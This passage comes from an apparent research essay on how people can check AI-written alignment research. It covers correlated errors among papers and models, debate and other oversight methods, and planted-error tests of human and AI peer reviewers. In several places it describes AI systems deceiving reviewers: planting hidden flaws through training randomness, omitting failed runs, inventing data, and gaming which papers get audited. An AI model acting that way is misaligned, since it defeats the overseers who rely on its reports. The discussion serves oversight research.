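Suppose each of ten papers has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning its result is three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, a reviewer who initially thinks the two are equally likely can multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of safety. The chance that the agent is unsafe is then about 0.002%.

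If the papers' errors are correlated, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent papers they are worth:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of papers and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. With ten papers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The odds that the agent is safe fall to 3^1.8, or about 7 to 1, so the chance that it is unsafe rises to about 12%.

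| Correlation between papers' errors | Ten papers are worth | Odds in favour of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | about 320 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | about 51 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | about 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 |

The formula comes from how averaging reduces noise. If each of *n* measurements has an error variance of σ², their average has a variance of σ²/*n* when the errors are independent, and of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* when every pair has correlation *r*. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would have that second variance. It cannot exceed 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand papers count as fewer than two independent ones, and the odds stay below 9 to 1.

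The formula assumes that all the papers are equally informative and that every pair has the same correlation. Using its result as an exponent, as here, is exact only if the errors are normally distributed. The correlation also has to be between the papers' errors, since agreement that arises because the agent really is safe doesn't weaken the papers' combined evidence. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation for alignment papers.

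When papers share an assumption that is either true or false, the formula can be far too optimistic. Suppose each paper has a 90% chance of favouring safety if the agent is safe and a 30% chance if it is unsafe, which is again a ratio of 3. But all ten papers depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each paper has a 90% chance of favouring safety even when the agent is unsafe. All ten papers favour safety, so the odds are:

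0.9¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 10 to 1

Averaged over both possibilities, one paper has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and for an unsafe agent the correlation between papers is only 0.14. With those figures, the formula gives odds of 57 to 1, nearly six times too high. A hundred more papers of the same kind would leave the true odds at 10 to 1, because an unsafe agent would still pass them all if the assumption were false. Testing the assumption would be much more useful, since reducing the doubt about it from 10% to 1% would raise the odds to about 100 to 1.

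### Where the correlation comes from

Some of the correlation between errors comes from the agents, which may share weights, training data or a reward model (the program that scores their answers during training). Some comes from reviewers with the same biases, and some from papers that use the same benchmarks, methods or assumptions. A reviewer can easily see that two papers use the same interpretability technique, but other connections are harder to find. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

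The best measurements show how often different models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even ones from different companies. Some of the overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would then agree on the correct answer and both be marked wrong.

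In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number to 1.9, and so did asking the models to reason step by step.

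Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same questions. That comparison favours people because the answer key was a vote among people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) avoided this problem by using questions about law, and found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

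These questions were all short and had known answers, so the results can't give a value of *r* for a collection of research papers. But they make independence implausible when the papers, or the reviews of them, come from similar models. Agents also choose overlapping research topics. When Wen and colleagues let their nine agents start wherever they liked, most soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers. Giving each agent a different starting direction, even a vague one, kept their ideas more varied and led to better scores.

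### Is research easier to evaluate than to produce?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that people can benefit from AI-written alignment research as long as they can recognise good work, which is usually easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike's counterexample is nutritional supplements, where buyers can't tell which ones work without laboratory equipment, so the market is full of poor products.

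Leike's best argument is that human research also depends on people being able to recognise a solution to alignment. If they couldn't, a person who found one would be unable to convince anyone else to use it. So anyone who expects people to solve the problem without AI already assumes that people can evaluate the answer. Carlsmith replies that this shows only that they can evaluate answers from other people, who are usually trying to get things right.

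Leike's evidence from peer review is weaker. A NeurIPS paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the two committees in the 2021 experiment agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced about 65% agreement. The committees also agreed on 94% of decisions about which papers to highlight, but choosing those at random at the same rate would have produced about 94% agreement too.

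In the most important objection, a commenter on Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that choosing strategies because they look promising to a reviewer also selects for strategies that fool the reviewer. Evaluating a paper can be much easier than writing it, but not when the paper is the most convincing of a thousand drafts. Leike partly accepts this and warns that work designed to mislead people may be much harder for them to evaluate. In his example, an AI system plants a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A person who didn't know this was possible would read the code and see nothing wrong.

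By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and was making a narrower case. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But he thinks the first automated researcher only needs to be about as good as human researchers, who could read and understand its work because it would be in their own field. If it chose ideas poorly, it could try many of them and repeat the most interesting experiments to check the results.

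A reader commenting below the essay points out that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this stops working if one model does most of the research. Repeating an experiment guards against chance results, but the same model would probably repeat its own errors of judgement. The reader adds that these judgements occur throughout routine work, such as deciding what to plot or which pattern to mention, so people can't check each one separately.

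The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues partly support both sides. Experts found serious faults in the agents' papers, as Leike would expect. But these experts had already spent months on the same questions, and reviewers of new research won't have that advantage.

### Starting with the research that people can check

Carlsmith is more worried than Leike about conceptual research, and proposes automating experimental research first. Agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual research, for example by testing methods of AI-assisted review or studying what happens inside models. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI systems to do biology or improve other AI systems will put a lot of effort into learning how to evaluate that work.

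A comment on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a good reason to doubt that this effort will carry over to alignment. Research that makes AI more capable eventually increases revenue, and a company whose attempt fails can try again. Alignment has no comparable measure, and some failures would be permanent. Companies could therefore become very good at evaluating work whose results arrive within a year or two and still be unable to evaluate a safety assessment. Carlsmith concedes that evaluation problems in other fields may have lower stakes, and that solutions there could come too late.

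Carlsmith also accepts that an overall safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this themselves to build a trustworthy automated researcher. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident, since people can misjudge how the evidence fits together even when every paper is correct. Their disagreement depends on how hard it is to combine the evidence about the first few generations of agents, when people still do most of the judging and the agents aren't much more capable than they are.

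Wen and colleagues propose a division of labour that could start immediately, in which agents work on problems with measurable outcomes and people design the measurements and work on vaguer questions. The agents' results give this some support, although Anthropic cautions that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat as the one it chose.

Designing a measurement is itself hard to supervise. If a benchmark for honesty rewards refusals, every method that agents develop with it will have the same flaw, and a hundred papers that use it could be worth little more than one. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to design the measurements eventually, which would make such flaws harder to spot. Wen and colleagues recommend developing methods on several datasets and testing them on entirely new ones. This helps with flaws in a particular dataset, but not if all the datasets are based on the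 same mistaken idea of honesty.

### Breaking judgements into smaller ones

Scalable oversight means methods that help people supervise AI work they couldn't evaluate by themselves. There is some evidence that AI help can improve review. Leike describes an OpenAI experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they did alone, although the task wasn't especially hard for people.

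One method is to split a difficult judgement into easier ones. To assess whether an agent is safe, a company could ask whether each experiment ran as described, whether its measure counts refusals as honesty, and whether the model in the experiment resembles the new agent. A person can settle the first two questions with the logs. The third still requires judgement, and a mistake there could invalidate the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know whether that is true of alignment research.

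Somebody also has to combine the answers. If a conclusion depends on ten judgements, each with a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. If the errors aren't independent, the reviewer also needs to know how they are related. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from safety engineering that uses a diagram called a Bayesian network to record how pieces of evidence depend on each other. The diagram would show how much the conclusion relies on a shared assumption, but only if somebody had noticed the assumption and included it.

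### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which one is right. The debaters narrow the argument to a single disputed step, so the person doesn't need to understand the whole assessment. But this works only if the model arguing against a false conclusion finds what is wrong with it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is:

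*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, one method's average for models from the same family, they would both accept 4.2%. With a correlation of 0.26, the average for different families, they would both accept 3.3%. Choosing a debater from another company helps only slightly. Halving both models' error rates would help more, reducing the 4.2% to 2.0%. In the actual data, pairs from different families shared slightly fewer errors by one method (8.9% against 9.8%) and slightly more by another (8.9% against 8.4%).

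Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

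The models in this study judged simple claims separately and never debated. Debate could do better than these figures suggest, because a model with an incentive to attack a claim might find flaws it would otherwise overlook. But Bowkis and colleagues object that debate usually treats a conclusion as a chain of logical steps, in which one broken step is enough to refute it. A safety assessment combines many uncertain and correlated pieces of evidence, and they argue that existing forms of debate have no good way to handle that.

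### Training on checkable tasks

Developers could also train agents on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to tasks without known answers. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones, since both require understanding what makes models lie. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to reproduce their errors. And people can't check whether the skill carried over unless they can already evaluate the harder task.

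The evidence so far isn't encouraging. In the study of scientific forecasts described earlier, training improved models' calibration in a new field but not their ability to rank hypotheses. Leike's team doesn't know why its own methods made so little difference on hard fuzzy tasks. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it had answers don't benefit from reasoning, in which case they were poor tests of the methods. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing on finished research whose results are known but too recent for a model to have seen.

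### Condensing many papers into a few

In their newest proposal, Bowkis and colleagues would have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new papers that people have time to check properly. They call this compactification. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the first agent's score would depend on how accurate those predictions were.

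This could reduce how much reviewers have to read, and it may be safer than having an agent pick the most important existing papers, which would require people to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose it for future research and report no tests of it. However, the score rewards agreement with the original papers whether or not they are right. If ten papers share a false assumption, a summary that repeats their conclusions perfectly will get full marks. A reviewer would still have to find the assumption, though she would have fewer pages to search.

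## Measuring how many errors reviewers miss

The argument by Bowkis and colleagues depends on errors that reviewers miss, but ordinary reviewing doesn't show how many there are. A planted-error test can count some of them. An organiser puts known flaws into papers, sends the papers out for review as usual and checks which flaws the reviewers report.

### How to plant an error

Suppose an organiser wants to use the invented honesty paper as a test. She starts with a sound version, in which the agent ran and reported everything properly, and plants four flaws:

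- The abstract gives a figure one point higher than the table does (minor).
- The training script uses only 200 of the 2,000 dialogues (serious).
- The conclusion covers all conversations, although every test prompt pressed the model to say something false (serious).
- The sentence that said how often the model refused to answer is missing (serious).

The organiser records the type and severity of each error, because a reviewer who finds only the first has found a quarter of the errors but none of the important ones. The second error also tests whether reviewers open the code.

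A test that plants errors in papers needs to measure both the share of those errors that reviewers find and the share of their objections that are correct. A reviewer who objects to every sentence will do very well on the first measure. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. One version of GPT-5.5 found 66 of them but made 704 comments, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct.

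Counting false alarms is harder than counting misses because real papers already contain errors. An alarm that matches nothing on the organiser's list may still be correct, so somebody has to check it.

### Reviewers at a medical journal

The best-known tests on people took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) describes a test in which researchers modified an accepted paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

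Richard Smith, a former editor of the journal, later described what seems to be the same test. He said he had planted eight errors and no reviewer found more than five. One of the reviewers replied in a letter to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, said there were others, and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted. His count therefore understated what he could have found, although an editor would still have learned of only three flaws.

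In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers and sent the papers to BMJ reviewers over several months. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-study package, and a third got no training. On the second paper, the untrained group found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.96 for the workshop group and 3.14 for the self-study group. About six months after the training, the differences were no longer significant. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies on training reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

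*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or roughly 30% of those present. If three reviewers each found 30% and their misses were independent, together they would find about 66% (1 − 0.7³). They would probably find fewer in practice, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. In all three papers, the error that reviewers in the trial caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments.

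Some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had enough reasons to reject the paper. Others discovered that the papers were altered versions of published articles and looked harder. The first effect would increase the number of missed errors and the second would reduce it, but nobody knows which was larger.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers did very badly in an early test on real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one of them. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

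The 6.1% is probably too low, because Son and colleagues thought unlisted errors were very unlikely and counted every alarm that wasn't on their list as false. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) checked whether the alarms were correct. They ran a GPT-5 checker, with a second pass to remove doubtful alarms, on published machine-learning papers, then examined 316 of its alarms and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most of these mistakes were minor, but evidently a published paper can contain several errors that nobody has listed. The scoring explains only part of the difference between 6.1% and 83%, because the checker was also newer and more elaborate than o3.

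Google's Paper Assistant Tool has the highest detection rate so far. It divides a paper into sections and uses more computing time on the difficult ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool found 26 of 29 errors from SPOT, while a single request to the same underlying model found 16. All 29 were errors in equations or proofs, and the grading was more lenient than in the original study. The errors were also public before the model came out, so its training data could have included some of the retraction notices.

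Two larger studies planted errors in papers from several fields. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered subjects from genomics to econometrics. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They also had each AI system review copies without the planted errors, to count false alarms.

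| Study | Errors | Share found by the best system | Its alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors, ten fields | 21% | 6% matched a listed error |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted, machine learning | 60% | People confirmed 83% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors, mathematics and computer science | 90% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted in 24 papers, eight fields | 72% | Not measured |
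| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% | 3% clearly false |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% | 13% clearly false |

The BMJ reviewers' 30% and the AI figures come from tests with different papers and different errors, so they don't show that AI reviewers are better than people. The BMJ errors were all flaws in method, while the AI tests include typos and wrong arithmetic. The AI results probably understate what AI reviewers can do now, since the newest models tested date from the first half of 2026.

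How someone uses a model matters about as much as which model it is. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 34% of the errors in the machine-learning papers. It found 73% when they gave it detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the agent with the short request only read the paper and replied, while the agent with detailed instructions wrote and ran programs to check the numbers. Two small models that other researchers had trained on conference reviews found less than 3% of the errors. Readers therefore learn very little from being told only that an AI reviewer checked a paper.

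More serious errors weren't always easier to find. In the machine-learning papers, the lowest severity level of Zubeldia and colleagues' "general" errors included typos, and the next level included contradictions between the methods and results. AI reviewers found 71% of the first group and 45% of the second.

False alarms were most common in mathematics. On clean machine-learning papers, 67% of the mathematical alarms were false, compared with about 3% of general ones. Software and language models judged which alarms were false, and people didn't check those judgements. A person checked the detections on one paper and agreed with the AI judges in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges had credited a reviewer with an error it hadn't found.

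Users' reactions also suggest that false alarms remain a problem. In a survey of authors who tried an earlier version of Google's tool at two conferences, 56% at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Nguyen and colleagues put their best-performing review software online, though with an older model. They found that about 39% of the 283 comments users voted down described a problem that didn't exist.

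### What the planted errors leave out

The score depends heavily on which errors the organiser plants. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models quickly found nearly all the errors, and he made the test harder mainly by deleting information. In *FLAWS* (2025), which plants errors that undermine a paper's key claims, GPT-5 found 39% even with ten guesses per paper. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built from GPT-5 found 60% of the errors they planted. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their own planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. These percentages are therefore better for comparing reviewers on the same test than for predicting how many real errors a reviewer will catch.

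Pooling the findings of every system in Litvak's test raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged either omission. This is bad for anyone reviewing research agents, because an agent that leaves out its failed runs creates the same kind of gap.

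Most tests also use errors that are easy to define, such as a wrong sign or a misquoted source. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls and inadequate experiments because people often disagree about them. But in the reviews of FARS's papers described earlier, weak experiments were by far the most common complaint. People may still be better than AI at finding such problems. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same conference papers, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as those on its novelty.

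Research agents may also make mistakes that nobody would think to plant. An organiser can reduce this problem by planting errors that audits have found in agents' papers, such as data invented after a crash.

### Estimating errors that nobody planted

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. The same method works for estimating the number of errors in a set of papers that two reviewers read separately.

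Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 4 on both lists. Together they have found 18. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 12, or a third. If she found a third of all the errors, her 10 are a third of the total:

Total ≈ 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

That leaves about 12 errors that neither reviewer saw. This number is rough, because the estimated total would be 40 with 3 shared errors and 24 with 5. Someone also has to remove false alarms before making the estimate. If three of the first reviewer's errors and two of the second's are false alarms, none of them shared, the estimated total drops to 9 × 8 / 4 = 18.

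The formula underestimates the total when reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the papers contain 60 errors, and 30 of them are omissions that neither reviewer would notice. The reviewers could still produce the same two lists, and the formula would still give 30. The estimate is also too low, though less so, when some errors are easier to find than others, because both reviewers find the easy ones and their lists overlap more.

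Zubeldia and colleagues knew the true number of errors, so their results show how large this effect can be. Of the 177 errors in the astrophysics papers, their own review system, Skepthical, found about 125, and Claude Code with detailed instructions found 108. The correlation between the errors they caught was 0.27, which means that about 87 errors were found by both. The formula then gives a total of 125 × 108 / 87, or about 155. The two systems had found 146 between them, so the formula would estimate 9 unseen errors, when there were actually 31. This pair was also relatively independent, since another pair had a correlation of 0.54.

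The formula can also overestimate the number of errors. If one reviewer checks only the arithmetic and the other only the references, they will find almost none of the same errors, however few there are.

A reviewer's scores on planted errors provide another estimate. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per published paper. If 83% of those are real, the checker found 3.9 real mistakes per paper, and if it finds 60% of all mistakes, the true average is about 6.5. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find, the estimate is too low.

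### What a random audit can prove

A group may care more about how many papers have a serious error than about the total number of errors. It can thoroughly audit a random sample of papers. Suppose it audits 30 and all pass. If a share *p* of all papers would fail, the chance of no failures in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so the group can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

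If no audited paper fails, dividing 3 by the number of papers audited gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. To show that fewer than 1% of papers would fail, the group would need about 300 audits without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that auditors catch every serious error. If they catch only 70% of the papers that should fail, the upper limit rises from 9.5% to about 14%. One way to estimate the share they catch is to give them papers with planted errors.

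### Dividing 400 hours among 200 papers

The following example uses invented numbers, and nobody has tested it as a procedure. An expert has 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to review 200 AI-written alignment papers. Agents could easily write that many, since Kong and colleagues report that FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours.

She could spend two hours on each paper. That is about as long as the BMJ reviewers took, since *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* gives their averages as 109 minutes without training and 117 with it. They found around 30% of the major errors. Instead, she divides the time unevenly:

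| Step | Papers | Time per paper | Total | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks | All 200 | 24 minutes | 80 hours | Omissions and badly designed experiments |
| Deep audits of the highest-stakes papers | 10 | 8 hours | 80 hours | Errors in the other 190 papers |
| Deep audits of a random sample | 30 of the other 190 | 8 hours | 240 hours | Rare failures, and flaws she doesn't recognise |

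For the checks that need little expert time, an AI reviewer reruns each paper's code and compares the text with the logs, and the expert verifies the most serious problems it flags. Suppose 40 papers contain a serious error and this step catches 28 of them. The agents correct those 28, which leaves 12 papers with serious errors.

She then audits the ten papers that matter most to the decision the research is meant to inform. These should include any paper whose benchmark many of the others use, even if the paper looks minor, because a flaw in the benchmark would affect every paper that uses it. She might still misjudge which papers matter.

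She draws the random sample only after the agents have handed in every paper and log. Otherwise they could take more care over the papers they expect her to audit. If all 12 faulty papers are among the other 190, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. But on average it will include only two, so about ten will go unaudited. She uses the sample mainly to check whether the earlier steps worked. If she finds a failure in it, she should audit more papers before anyone relies on the batch.

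If all 30 pass, as many as 16 of the 190 could still be faulty at 95% confidence. The random sample also wouldn't expose a mistake that she and the agents both make. If all 200 papers count refusals as honesty and she thinks this is reasonable, she will pass them all. A colleague could plant a few errors in the papers she is about to audit, but only of kinds the colleague has thought of.
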